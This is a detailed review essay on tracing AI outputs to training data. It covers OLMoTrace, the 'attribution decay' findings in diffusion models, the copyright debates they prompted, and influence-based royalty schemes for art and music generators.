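Many users mainly need a source that supports the model's answer. A doctor checking a model's advice about a drug needs a reliable page that states the dose. The model need not have trained on that page, and if the guidance has changed, a page published after training would be better. Worledge and colleagues point out that influence methods can return sources irrelevant to an answer's content, which wouldn't help the doctor. But if the advice is wrong, a page with the right dose doesn't explain the mistake or show a developer how to correct the model. Worledge and colleagues argue that some uses need both kinds of attribution. Someone drafting a legal document with a model needs to know both whether the text follows local law and which training documents it borrows from.

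Searching for resemblance is also feasible at a scale where influence functions are not. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a public tool that finds exact matches between a model's output and its entire training data. It works with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is open. For the largest, the data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in five steps:

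1. Find the longest word-for-word matches in the output, without crossing sentence or line boundaries.
2. Keep the matches that are least likely by chance, judging by how common their tokens are. An output of 450 tokens keeps 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping matches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by BM25, using the prompt and the output as the query.

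The first step is fast because an index sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it. This puts passages that begin the same way next to each other, so a single lookup finds the longest match from any starting word. The tool takes about 4.5 seconds for an average output.

In one example, OLMo generates the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. A user can open a matching document, read the surrounding text and often follow a link to the original web page. This helps the user judge the claim, but the match alone doesn't confirm it, because the page may be unreliable or its writer may be rejecting the claim. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes, supporting evidence or citations.

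This warning is easy to forget when looking at a match. In a Tolkien-style story by OLMo, the words "I'm going on an adventure" match a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Liu and colleagues call such a document a "potential source", but the same words could appear in many other documents, and the tool shows at most ten. In another example, the matching text is a step in a calculation that OLMo might have computed itself.

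*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that merging overlapping matches can create a longer highlighted passage that never occurs as a whole in the training data. If one document contains "the old harbour clock" and another contains "harbour clock struck twelve", the tool could highlight "the old harbour clock struck twelve".

Copied text can lack a long match with its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a match into shorter pieces that many documents share, so the true source of a longer snippet often no longer ranks first.

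The matching words may also have little to do with what the user wants to explain. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies OLMoTrace to moral judgments by an OLMo model and reports that 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision. Decisions are usually short, so a small share is expected, but a user who sees many highlights could easily assume that they explain the decision.

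Exact matching misses paraphrases, which a search by internal representation can find. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, include such a search in Steerling-8B, a model designed to make its outputs easier to explain. Under the heading "Similarity not causation", they specify that training data attribution should return the passages D with the highest values of

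sim(r(output), r(D)),

where r is the model's own representation. They require only that the model represents the passages and the output similarly, and don't claim that the passages influenced it. This gives users a way to look through related training data.

Steerling-8B's developers say that similarity should reflect the model's own representation and not an outside measure, and that using the same encoder for search and prediction guarantees this. But a different model produced the index's embeddings of about 11 billion passages, and a small network translates Steerling's representation into that model's space. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and a passage may rank highly because of how the other model embeds it. When given a passage's own embedding, the search returned that passage among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that compressing the index loses little,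 but it doesn't test the translation.

Madsen and colleagues also call their method "a scalable proxy for influence". This is a stronger claim than saying that it measures similarity, and it needs evidence from removing training examples, because Yu and colleagues found by retraining that the examples most related to a fact may not be the ones the model's answer depends on.

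## Removing one image or one artist from an image generator

Retraining a large image generator without each of its training images in turn is too expensive for anyone to do. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, avoided most of this cost by building image generators from which they could remove any one image, or everything by one artist, after training. As the training set grew, removing any single image, person or artist changed the generated pictures less. This finding is much weaker than the conclusion in some press reports that nobody can show where such a picture came from.

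The generators are diffusion models, the type used in Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Training uses images with random noise added, and the model learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step until an image remains. A text prompt can guide the process. If two models receive the same prompt and random noise, any difference between their pictures comes from a difference between the models.

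### An ensemble with removable data

Training an ordinary model adjusts all its parameters using all the data, so switching off some parameters doesn't remove the influence of any one image. Dai and Gifford instead built each generator as an ensemble of complete diffusion models, each trained separately on a different subset of the data. At each step, every model predicts the noise and the ensemble averages the predictions. To remove an image or an artist's work, they switch off every model trained on it and average the predictions of the rest.

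With four components, six units can each have a different pair:

| Unit | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | | |
| B | yes | | yes | |
| C | yes | | | yes |
| D | | yes | yes | |
| E | | yes | | yes |
| F | | | yes | yes |

Removing A means switching off components 1 and 2. Components 3 and 4 were not trained on A, but together they were trained on all the other units. Removing one unit always leaves every other unit in at least one remaining component, provided that each unit is assigned to the same number of components and no two units are assigned to the same set. Removing A would also remove B only if all of B's components were among A's. Since both units have the same number of components, their sets would then be identical, which is not allowed.

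If each unit goes to half of the n components, the number of units the ensemble can tell apart is

n! / ((n/2)!)²,

which is 6 for four components and 184,756 for twenty. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), an earlier version of the study, most of the ensembles had 22 components, enough for 705,432 units. Testing every image in a set of 50,000 by retraining would take 50,001 training runs.

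The removal is exact in the sense that the remaining components were never trained on the unit, but it also changes the weight of other units. In the table, F is in the training data of half the components before A's removal and of all the remaining ones afterwards. With 22 components, each removal switches off about half of the ensemble, which could alter a picture even if the removed unit had no influence on it. A changed picture is therefore weak evidence that the unit mattered, while an unchanged one is stronger evidence that it didn't, because the picture stayed the same even with about half of the ensemble switched off.

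Dai and Gifford also trained 24 ordinary diffusion models on the same datasets as their ensembles. The two types scored similarly on a standard measure of image quality, though ensembles trained on little data made blurrier pictures.

### The counterfactual radius

For each generated picture y, Dai and Gifford remove every unit in turn and generate the picture again with the same noise. The counterfactual radius is the largest change that any of these removals causes:

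radius(y) = maxᵢ distance(y, yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the picture the model produces without unit i. If removing three artists in turn changes a picture by 2, 3 and 11, its radius is 11. A small radius means that no single removal made much difference.

They measured distance in two main ways. Geometric distance compares the pictures pixel by pixel. Semantic distance compares their embeddings from OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with captions, so it depends more on what the pictures show.

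The study used 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, clothing, celebrities' faces and works of art. The average radius fell as the number of training images N rose, roughly following a power law:

average radius ≈ c · N⁻ᵃ,

where c and a are positive constants. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in data shrinks the radius by the same factor. The fit had an R² of 0.85 for geometric distance and 0.59 for semantic distance, so the number of images accounts for much more of the variation in the first than in the second. Dai and Gifford call the decline attribution decay.

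A unit was a single image in 16 of the ensembles, every photograph of one person in six, and every work by one artist in two. For all three kinds of unit, the radii were significantly smaller with the largest training set than with the smallest. The radius is a maximum over the units that could be removed, and a larger training set usually has more of them, so the definition alone would tend to make the radii larger.

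The overall fit does mix different kinds of image, however. The smallest sets contain simple digits or clothes and the largest contains faces, so some of the trend could reflect what the images show. Dai and Gifford therefore ran further tests within a single collection:

| Alternative explanation or condition | Test | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off components creates the effect | Retrain ordinary models without each image | 256 and 1,024 digits |
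| The effect disappears when users give prompts | Generate faces from text prompts | 712 to 162,770 faces |
| The effect disappears when users choose a class | Ask for a particular digit | 256 to 8,192 digits |
| Each removal takes out a smaller share of the data | Always divide the data into 96 units | 256 to 8,192 digits |
| Larger sets get fewer passes over each image | Give both sets the same number of passes | 10,627 and 162,770 faces |

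In each test, the radius was significantly smaller for the largest set than for the smallest. In the test with 96 units, removing one unit took out about three digits from the smallest set and about 85 from the largest, yet removing the 85 changed the pictures less. The units were random groups, so similar digits remained in the other 95. Removing 85 digits in the same unusual handwriting might have had a much larger effect.

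The retraining test used 1,282 separately trained models, one for each of the two full sets and 1,280 with a single image left out. It shows that the decline doesn't depend on ensembles, at least for small sets of digits. Training randomness alone can change a picture when a model is retrained, but this is true for both set sizes.

The 2024 version compares ensembles with retraining more closely, on sets of 384 images. Dai and Gifford kept the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, and replaced the removed image with a black one. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, they listed the eight training images that most resembled it and the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists shared at least one image for 272 pictures with the ensemble and 283 with retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance. Resemblance was therefore a fairly poor guide to influence, even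 with only 384 training images. The similar counts from the ensemble and retraining are encouraging, but the two methods could still disagree about which images are influential.

Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble on digits whose pixels were all either black or white, which makes an exact match possible. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 had a radius of zero, meaning they didn't change at all. According to the 2024 version, they randomly divided 59,984 training images into 190 units, so each removal took out about 316 images. Each removal also switched off only two of the 20 components, which disturbed the ensemble much less than removals in the main experiments did.

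### When the closest match survives its own removal

Dai and Gifford used the same ensembles to test attribution by resemblance. For each generated picture, they found the closest training image and credited the unit containing it. They then removed that unit, generated the picture again and looked for the closest image in the original training set. If the match is the same, the removed unit can't have been necessary for it, because the model that made the second picture was trained without that unit.

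The match can also change for unrelated reasons, such as the loss of half of the components. To correct for this, they measured how often the match changes when they remove a random unit instead. The false attribution rate is

P(same match after removing the matched unit) / P(same match after removing a random unit).

Suppose the match stays the same 57% of the time after its own removal and 95% of the time after a random removal. The false attribution rate is then 0.57/0.95 = 0.60. Without dividing by 0.95, the rate would be 0.57, because some false matches would change by accident and count as correct. The formula assumes that these accidental changes are equally common for true and false matches.

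The rate rose almost steadily with the size of the training set in two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on digits and one on clothing, though it rose faster in one series than in the other. Using embeddings instead of pixels to find the closest image gave a similar trend.

An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. When Dai and Gifford removed everything by Campin, the picture changed significantly. Another ensemble, trained on 50,000 artworks, produced a picture closest to *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. When they removed everything by Jones, that picture remained largely unchanged.

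The Jones example is more convincing, because losing half of the components of an ensemble trained on so few artworks might have changed the first picture even if Campin's paintings hadn't influenced it. The amount of data alone doesn't determine how much an individual picture changes. The illustration in Gordon (2026), *When AI art has no author*, an article for MIT's news site, shows a portrait from a model trained on works by 744 artists, surrounded by more than 200 versions that each leave out one artist. They all look extremely similar. The ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks also had 744 artists, so this was probably the same small collection.

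In this test, a match counts as false if the model would have produced a picture with the same closest image even without training on the matched image or artist. Jones's paintings may have made the picture slightly more like *View of Castel Gandolfo*, but the match would still count as false if other landscapes were enough to keep that painting the closest. Removing an artist could even change a picture's colours noticeably without changing its closest match. A high false attribution rate therefore shows that the matched image or artist was rarely necessary for the match, but not whether it contributed to the picture.

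### Fifty documents that give the same answer

In *When AI art has no author* (2026), MIT's press release about the study, Dai reasons that if removing a piece of data doesn't change the output, that piece didn't affect it. If this is true of every piece when it alone is removed, he thinks it makes little sense to attribute the output "to any one of them".

A model that only counts words shows how far this reasoning applies. Suppose 50 training documents name Paris as the city where a treaty was signed, and 10 name Lyon. The model gives each city a probability equal to its share of the documents and answers with the more probable one.

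| Documents removed | Probability of Paris | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50/60 = 0.833 | Paris |
| One that gives Paris | 49/59 = 0.831 | Paris |
| Thirty that give Paris | 20/30 = 0.667 | Paris |
| All fifty that give Paris | 0/10 = 0 | Lyon |

Removing any single document doesn't change the answer, so it has a counterfactual radius of zero. Yet the model answers Paris only because of those 50 documents. Adding up their individual effects understates their combined effect. Each removal lowers the probability of that answer by about 0.003, for a total of 0.14, but removing all 50 together lowers it by 0.83.

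Philosophers call this overdetermination, when an event has several causes and none is necessary because the others would have been enough. Dai and Gifford, citing the philosopher David Lewis, define a picture as attributable to a unit if leaving out that unit, with all else equal, would have led to a different picture. Overdetermination is a well-known difficulty for definitions of cause like this one. None of the 50 documents meets the condition on its own, but the group does.

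Dai's statement about "any one of them" is therefore reasonable if attribution requires a single unit that is necessary for the output. The MIT release goes further by saying that the connection between a picture and its sources has "disappeared". But in the word-count model, the connection between the 50 documents and the answer is as strong as it could be.

Dai and Gifford write that their results concern single units and don't rule out attribution to larger groups. They use this distinction to explain why other attribution methods seem to work. Researchers usually test those methods by removing many examples at once, as Park and colleagues did with image-caption pairs. In the 2024 version of the paper, Dai and Gifford also list as a limitation that they never remove several sources in combination.

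Removing one image may hardly change a model, but removing a whole class of images did change it in one of Dai and Gifford's experiments. They removed each class of digit or clothing as a unit, either by switching off components or by retraining. Pictures of the removed class generally became rarer with both methods. Pullovers were an apparent exception, which they attribute to errors by the program that sorted the pictures.

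Dai and Gifford point out that treating the whole training set as one unit would make every picture attributable, but not usefully. They leave open whether a smaller grouping would avoid attribution decay. That grouping would have to be broader than one person or artist, such as a school of painting. Other researchers have tried using unlearning to remove such groups.

### Why the effect of one unit shrinks

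Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decay comes from redundancy. Important features occur in many training images, so a model trained without one image can still learn almost everything it would have learned from it. A thousand paintings of harbours contain much the same information about masts, reflections and evening light, even if none is a copy of another.

Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023) strongly support this idea in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They trained two networks on non-overlapping halves of an image collection. With enough images, the two networks learned nearly the same distribution of pictures. This suggests that replacing every image in a model's training set with others of the same kind would give nearly the same results. A removal test would then find that even half of the data had little influence,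 although the model learned to generate images entirely from that data.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured a simple form of redundancy in a language model. They used 1,000 unique question-and-answer records and another 100 that each came in five versions: the original and four copies with one token of the answer changed. They fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo 1,000 times, each time on a random half of this data. For each record, they compared the average loss of models trained with and without it.

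| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a record on the model's loss on that record | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the record's (BLEU) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

When a record had near-duplicates, its measured effect on itself fell to about a third, but the model reproduced its answer about five times as closely. Much of the influence now came from the other versions of the record. When Meeus and colleagues left out one version, at least one of the other four was still in the training data 15 times out of 16.

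They found the same pattern in ordinary photographs. In a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, one image had an influence of 0.6680 on the model's prediction for that same image, and a near-duplicate had an influence of 0.6681. A test that measured only the image's influence on its own prediction would miss the near-duplicate's almost equal contribution.

Influence functions have a related weakness. In their study of grammar, Dai and colleagues note that influence scores may miss redundant sentences if only the removal of the whole group has a measurable effect. Ranking sentences by their individual scores could then leave out every member of an important group.

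If redundancy causes attribution decay, removing duplicates from the training data should make each remaining image more influential, as Dai and Gifford predict. Developers usually remove duplicates to stop models from memorising images, so the same step could reduce copying and make attribution easier.

### Memorised images and larger models

Dai and Gifford describe an average trend and acknowledge that a large model can still produce an attributable picture. Earlier research found that commercial-scale models trained on about a billion images produce near-identical copies of training images at a rate of around one in a million.

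One proposed way for a developer to avoid attributable pictures is to measure each picture's radius and generate new ones until the radius is low enough. With an ordinary model, this would take far too much retraining, so the developer would first have to build the model as an ensemble. The procedure would probably catch a copy of an image that occurs only once in the data, since removing that image should change the picture. It could miss a copy of a famous painting. If the training data includes 500 photographs of the painting as separate units, removing any one of them would make almost no difference, so the copy would have a very small radius. To catch it, the developer would have to find all 500 and treat them as one unit.

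The same problem affects privacy. Dai and Gifford argue that generated faces are often causally independent of the people in the training data, and that this effectively protects those people's privacy. Their argument is more plausible when a unit contains every photograph of a person, as in their experiments with celebrities. It can be badly wrong for single records. In tests by Meeus and colleagues, records with near-duplicates had less individual influence but were easier to extract.

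The largest training set in the study had 162,770 images, and the largest commercial ones have about 6,000 times as many. The 2024 version extends its fitted line to 100 million images and predicts a radius of around 7, a difference too small to see. The measured trend covers less than three powers of ten, and this extrapolation adds almost three more. The trend was also less certain for other measures of similarity. With one of them, DINOv2, the decline across the ensembles wasn't statistically significant in 2024 (p = 0.06), although the 2026 version reports significant declines in repeated analyses with DINOv2 and another measure.

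Dataset size may also be the wrong basis for extrapolation. Most of the collections in the study contain one broad kind of image, such as digits or faces, and adding more faces to a collection of faces makes most facial features more redundant. A billion images from the web are much more varied. If only six of them show a rare orchid, adding a million photographs of cats won't make those six less important to a picture of the orchid. The redundancy conjecture therefore implies that an image's influence depends on how many other training images could replace it, and there may be few of these even in a very large dataset.

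MIT's release describes attribution decay in language models as an open question. Dai and Gifford think it is likely, because redundancy comes from the data rather than the type of model. Research on facts gives this view some support. Yu and colleagues retrained models without any example stating a set of facts, and the models still answered most questions about those facts correctly. But a model could hardly learn an invented fact that appeared in only one article if that article were missing from its training data, however much other text the data contained.

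A radius would also be harder to define for text. Suppose a model gives "harbour" a probability of 0.401 and "port" 0.400 at the same point in a story. Removing almost any document could reverse their order, and the rest of the story might then develop differently. The removed document would have a large radius even if it had nothing to do with harbours. Measuring changes in the probability of a fixed text would avoid this problem, but would not show what the model would have written.

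### The argument about copyright

To prove infringement, a copyright owner generally has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar. Dai and Gifford write that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access" if a company collects enough data. They cite a guide to clean-room procedures, in which programmers who have never seen a competitor's code write their own version. Any similarity between the two programs must then have an explanation other than copying. A model that produces the same picture as a painting it was not trained on seems to provide the same kind of evidence.

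The comparison with a clean room has two weaknesses. First, the model that made the disputed picture was trained on the painting, unlike the model in the test. The 2024 version says that an unattributable picture "needs no access" to any given piece of training data, but that doesn't show that the developer had no access. Second, a clean room works only if the programmers haven't seen copies of the code either, and a model trained without one photograph of a painting may still have trained on many others.

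Dai discusses such a case in Yavuz (2026), *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, a column in *The Art Newspaper*. The example is David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*. Dai says a model trained without Hockney's works might still produce something like it if the data contained traces of the painting. Yavuz gives parodies and partial views as examples, and suggests that someone could then argue in court that there was no infringement. But if the model learned the resemblance from parodies of the painting, the resemblance still comes partly from Hockney's work.

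Paul Melcher, who has worked in photo licensing for more than 20 years, makes a similar objection on the website Kaptur. He says that removing a file doesn't remove the work, because the work survives in reproductions, crops and descriptions. He also objects that the argument turns the scale of data collection into a legal defense. Dai himself told Yavuz that it was "sort of ironic" that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". He added that if every artist withdrew their work, there would be no model.

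*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) introduces near access-freeness, an attempt to turn the idea of access into a mathematical guarantee. A model meets this standard if it is not much more likely to produce any given output than a model trained without the copyrighted work. The method splits the data into two parts, trains a model on each and combines the models. If a work occurs in only one part, one of the two models was trained without it. Copies in both parts would defeat this protection, just as duplicates can make the counterfactual radius misleadingly small.

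*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet the definition and still let users obtain a work word for word. The guarantee covers only a single prompt written independently of the training data, not a series of prompts or a prompt based on the ideas in a work, which copyright doesn't protect.

Press coverage presented the new study as bad news for artists. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* reports that even if a picture looks exactly like an artist's work, removing that work from the training data would leave the picture the same. The experiments don't support this claim for exact copies, and the study's warning about memorised images suggests that it is sometimes false. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) more cautiously says that a picture might still resemble a Picasso after all of Picasso's work is removed.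 That is possible if other painters' imitations remain in the data.

In the MIT release, James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, says reliable attribution would show whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence. But he says the study gives reason to expect attribution to fail for the models people care about, so courts will need other ways to assess copying. The results weaken one common kind of evidence, a generated picture shown beside the training image it most resembles, but they don't make a detailed copy any more likely to be a coincidence. If a generated picture repeats an unusual composition down to the position of each figure, the composition almost certainly came from the original work or copies of it, even if no one can say which file the model learned it from.

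Gifford, by contrast, told MIT that companies should change their models so that they can show the outputs aren't derived from particular people or works. Melcher answers that this treats making a model's pictures untraceable as an achievement in following the law. A low radius can also result from many copies, so the test Gifford has in mind would at most show that a picture doesn't depend on any one unit.

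Some legal claims don't depend on tracing a picture to its training data. Yavuz notes that a company could still be liable for how it trained its model, regardless of the outputs. Melcher recommends that photographers argue instead that generated images have destroyed the market for licences. By his account, two American judges disagreed about this kind of argument within days of each other in June 2025. Judge Alsup rejected it in a case against Anthropic. Judge Chhabria wrote in a case against Meta that it would often be decisive, but ruled for Meta because the writers who sued hadn't made the argument or collected the evidence.

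## Crediting artists and musicians: style groups, songs and royalties

A licensing scheme could pay artists without a court deciding whether each picture is a copy, but it would still need a method for deciding whom to pay. Testing such a method requires outputs with a known source. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023), Wang, Efros and colleagues created such outputs by adding sources to a finished model instead of removing them.

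The researchers tuned a separate copy of Stable Diffusion on each source, which they called an exemplar. An exemplar was either one photograph of an object or a few pictures in one style, such as paintings by Cézanne. The tuning linked the exemplar to a made-up word, V*, so that the prompt "a painting of flower in the style of V* art" would produce a picture influenced by the exemplar. They made over 4 million pictures with more than 18,000 tuned models.

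An attribution method then had to find the exemplar among a million random web images. Wang and colleagues tested six image encoders, each of which ranked the images by embedding similarity. The top ten results contained between 19% and 55% of the exemplar images for objects, but only 17% to 23% for styles. Even on styles, general encoders such as CLIP and DINO did better than ALADIN, which was built to describe artistic style. Somepalli and colleagues (2024) later trained a style encoder to match generated pictures to training images, but the retraining experiments below use general encoders as their similarity baseline.

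The design guarantees that the exemplar changed the model. But this kind of tuning is meant to make the outputs look like the exemplar, and Wang and colleagues dropped the object categories where they didn't. An image that influenced an output without resembling it could therefore never count as the right answer. The researchers acknowledge that the original training images also influence the outputs, so some of the million images counted as wrong may deserve credit too.

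They also tuned models on sets of unrelated photographs. An encoder's score on the exemplars predicted well how successfully it found these photographs in sets of up to 100 (correlations of 0.79 or higher), but not in sets of 1,000 (a correlation of only 0.10). Their final method gives training images percentages that estimate the probability that each image was the exemplar. These percentages are not royalty shares, although they look like them.

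### Removing a whole style by unlearning

Dai and Gifford left open whether groups broader than one artist would escape attribution decay. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, study such groups by estimating what would happen if a whole artistic style were missing from the training data. Their method replaces retraining with unlearning:

1. Train one model on all the styles.
2. For each style, copy the model and train the copy to treat descriptions of that style as if they described another. To unlearn Abstractionism, for example, the copy might learn to respond to "dynamic forms, energetic" as the full model responds to "grayscale, sketchy, soft shading".
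3. During this training, keep the copy's predictions for all the other styles close to the full model's.
4. Score each style by how much less probable the generated picture is under the copy.

The score for style k and picture x is

score(k, x) = ELBO(x; full model) − ELBO(x; copy without k),

where the ELBO is a lower bound on the log-probability, which is easier to compute than the log-probability itself.

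Murata and colleagues compared the scores with those from models retrained without each group. They began with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, using a version of the unlearning step that needs no prompts. The table shows how often each method and retraining identified the same group as most influential. DAS and D-TRAK are gradient methods adapted to diffusion models. "Unlearning the picture" makes the model forget the generated picture, then finds the training images on which the model has become worse.

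| Method | CIFAR-10 classes | Artistic styles |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 45.6% |
| DAS | 71.6% | – |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| D-TRAK | 60.9% | – |
| TRAK | 11.8% | – |
| Unlearning the picture | – | 4.7% |
| Guessing | 10.0% | 6.3% |

On CIFAR-10, GUDA and DAS were almost equally accurate, but GUDA was much faster. It took about 2 hours for 2,048 pictures, compared with 35 hours for DAS and 208 for retraining. GUDA's accuracy depends on how the model unlearns. With another unlearning procedure, agreement fell to 61.9%, below that of CLIP similarity.

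Some of the disagreement comes from the reference itself. When Murata and colleagues replaced the ELBO with a closer estimate of the log-probability, the same retrained models gave a different top class for about a third of the pictures. By this second measure, GUDA still identified the top class most often, but DAS, D-TRAK and even CLIP similarity ranked all ten classes more accurately. GUDA might therefore be better suited to a scheme that pays only the main contributor than to one that divides the money among everyone.

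The test on artistic styles controls for subject matter by using the same 20 subjects, such as dogs and towers, in each of 60 styles. Some authorship studies do something similar by having every author write about every topic. The prompts describe a style without naming it. Murata and colleagues scored 320 pictures against 16 of the styles. GUDA's lead over CLIP is good evidence that the style a picture most resembles is often not the one whose removal from the training data matters most. GUDA uses CLIP to choose the replacement styles in step 2, but choosing them at random still gave 44.7%.

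GUDA still failed to match retraining on more than half of these pictures, and Murata and colleagues did not run DAS or D-TRAK on styles. Both the full and the retrained models also started from Stable Diffusion, which had already learned from a great deal of art, so leaving out the 400 Cubist pictures doesn't show what a model would produce if it had never seen Cubism. The comparison also concerns only the order of the styles, so it doesn't show whether removing a style would change a picture noticeably.

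### Attributing one element of a picture

The subject of a generated picture might come from some training images and its brushwork from others. In *Concept-TRAK*, Park, Lai and colleagues (2026) try to trace one such element at a time. Their method resembles concept influence in language models, but they change the loss for the training images as well as the quantity measured on the output, so that both gradients concern the chosen concept instead of the whole picture.

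An earlier version, *Concept-TRAK* (2025), tests attribution on a model trained on coloured shapes that include no red triangles. The researchers then ask the model for a red triangle. No training image can be the source of the whole picture, so the model has to combine what it learned from other red shapes and from triangles of other colours. An attribution for the concept "red" counts as correct when the training images it ranks highest are red.

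Park and colleagues report substantial improvements over earlier methods, which weren't designed to separate concepts. But a program that searched for red images would pass this test perfectly, so the method still needs a removal experiment. For style, one could remove the top images for "watercolour" and check whether the model can still paint in watercolour and whether it still draws the same subjects.

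### Influence and resemblance in music

Music has an established system for paying royalties, and YouTube's Content ID already detects songs in uploaded videos and passes revenue to their owners. In *Computational Copyright*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues propose a similar system for generated music, which would pay owners based on the estimated influence of their music on the output. They tested it on two models that generate notes rather than audio. One was trained on 5,000 excerpts of mostly classical piano music, and the other was fine-tuned on 28,000 excerpts of pop melodies and harmonies.

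The estimates were checked by retraining the models without random subsets of the data and calculating a rank correlation, similar to the linear datamodeling score, based on the probability of each generated piece. LoGra is an influence function with compressed gradients. MERT and CLAP are audio encoders. Melodic identity is the share of notes that match when two melodies are lined up.

| Method | Piano | Pop |
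|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 0.354 | 0.410 |
| TRAK | 0.301 | 0.366 |
| Melodic identity | – | 0.068 |
| MERT similarity | – | 0.016 |
| CLAP similarity | – | 0.014 |
| Random scores | 0.009 | 0.004 |

Deng and colleagues call the correlations for LoGra and TRAK reasonably high. They are far better than chance, but with a correlation of 0.41, many payments could still go to the wrong people. The correlation also ignores the sizes of the effects, which proportional payments would depend on.

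The near-zero results for similarity are less serious than they look, because they depend on all 28,000 excerpts, most of which sound nothing like the output. Someone looking for a copied song cares only about the few closest excerpts. When Deng and colleagues ranked the excerpts by LoGra score, the few at the top were more similar to the outputs than most others were. The few at the bottom, which LoGra estimated had made the outputs less probable, were also more similar than most. A song that begins like the output but continues differently could plausibly make the output less probable.

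Fifteen students then rated pairs of generated and training pieces for similarity. Their ratings agreed well with MERT's similarity scores and were also higher at both ends of the LoGra ranking. Perceived resemblance may therefore indicate that a song had a strong effect, but not whether the effect was positive.

Deng and colleagues are most concerned about "hidden influencers", excerpts with high influence scores that don't sound like the output. When they removed some of these and retrained the model five times, the generated piece became less probable than when they removed random excerpts. This is the best evidence in the study that paying for resemblance would leave out real contributors, though the reported test seems to cover only one generated piece.

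They also simulated royalties for 500 generated pieces, paying the owners of the most influential excerpts for each. The table shows the share of the royalties that would go to the best-paid 1% of excerpts. The last column, calculated for comparison, shows what that share would be if the scheme chose excerpts at random and paid them equally.

| Excerpts paid per piece | Equal shares | More for higher ranks | Random excerpts, equal shares |
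|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 57% |
| 10 | 13.0% | 22.7% | 12% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 13.7% | 3.5% |
| 500 | 2.6% | 10.8% | 2.0% |

A platform can make incomes more or less equal by changing the payment rule, as Deng and colleagues conclude, but the extreme inequality in the first row comes mostly from the size of the simulation. If the royalty for each of 500 pieces goes to one excerpt, at least 27,500 of the 28,000 excerpts earn nothing. With equal shares, the influence scores made incomes only slightly less equal than a lottery would have.

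### Unlearning a generated song

Commercial music generators mostly produce sound, which makes the problem much larger. Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, worked at Sony with a model trained on 115,000 tracks, or about 4,356 hours of music. Unlearning each track separately would take far too long, so they adapted the method of unlearning the output. The model forgets the generated song, and each training track's score is the resulting rise in the model's loss on that track:

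score(track) = loss(track; model after forgetting the song) − loss(track; original model).

Even this takes about 20 minutes on one high-end processor for the unlearning and five hours on eight of them for the losses.

To choose the settings, Choi and colleagues had the model forget one of its training tracks and checked whether that track got the highest score. In an early version, the forgotten track's average rank was about 6,616. The model processes two minutes of audio at a time and pads shorter tracks with silence, so forgetting a short track mostly meant forgetting silence. Once they excluded the silence from unlearning, the forgotten track always ranked first. This check is useful for finding bugs, but a similarity search would also rank a track as most similar to itself.

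They then scored the training tracks for 16 generated songs and compared the results with four other methods:

| Method | What it compares | Correlation with unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Internal states of the music model | 0.56 |
| CLAP | Embeddings from a general audio encoder | 0.46 |
| CLEWS | Embeddings trained to recognise versions of the same piece | 0.32 |
| RPS | Last-layer states, weighted by training error | 0.11 |

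Unlearning and resemblance therefore overlap but differ considerably. Some of the overlap with CLAP may come from how Choi and colleagues tuned the unlearning method. They assumed that making the model forget a track should mainly affect similar tracks, and preferred settings whose top 100 results were close to that track by CLAP. The music model also takes its text prompts as CLAP embeddings, so CLAP isn't entirely independent of the model.

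The study has no retraining test, so it can't show whether the differences from CLAP are improvements or errors. Another Sony team tested the underlying method on images in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026). For each of 20 generated pictures, they removed the top-ranked 2% of training images, retrained the model from scratch and generated the picture again from the same random noise. They repeated this six times for each method. In the table, 0.5 means the pictures changed no more than after removing random images, and 1 means they always changed more. MUCS, the team's own method, also unlearns the picture but keeps training on the other data at the same time.

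| Method | CIFAR-10 | Artworks | Captioned photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning the picture, as adapted for music | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
| DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
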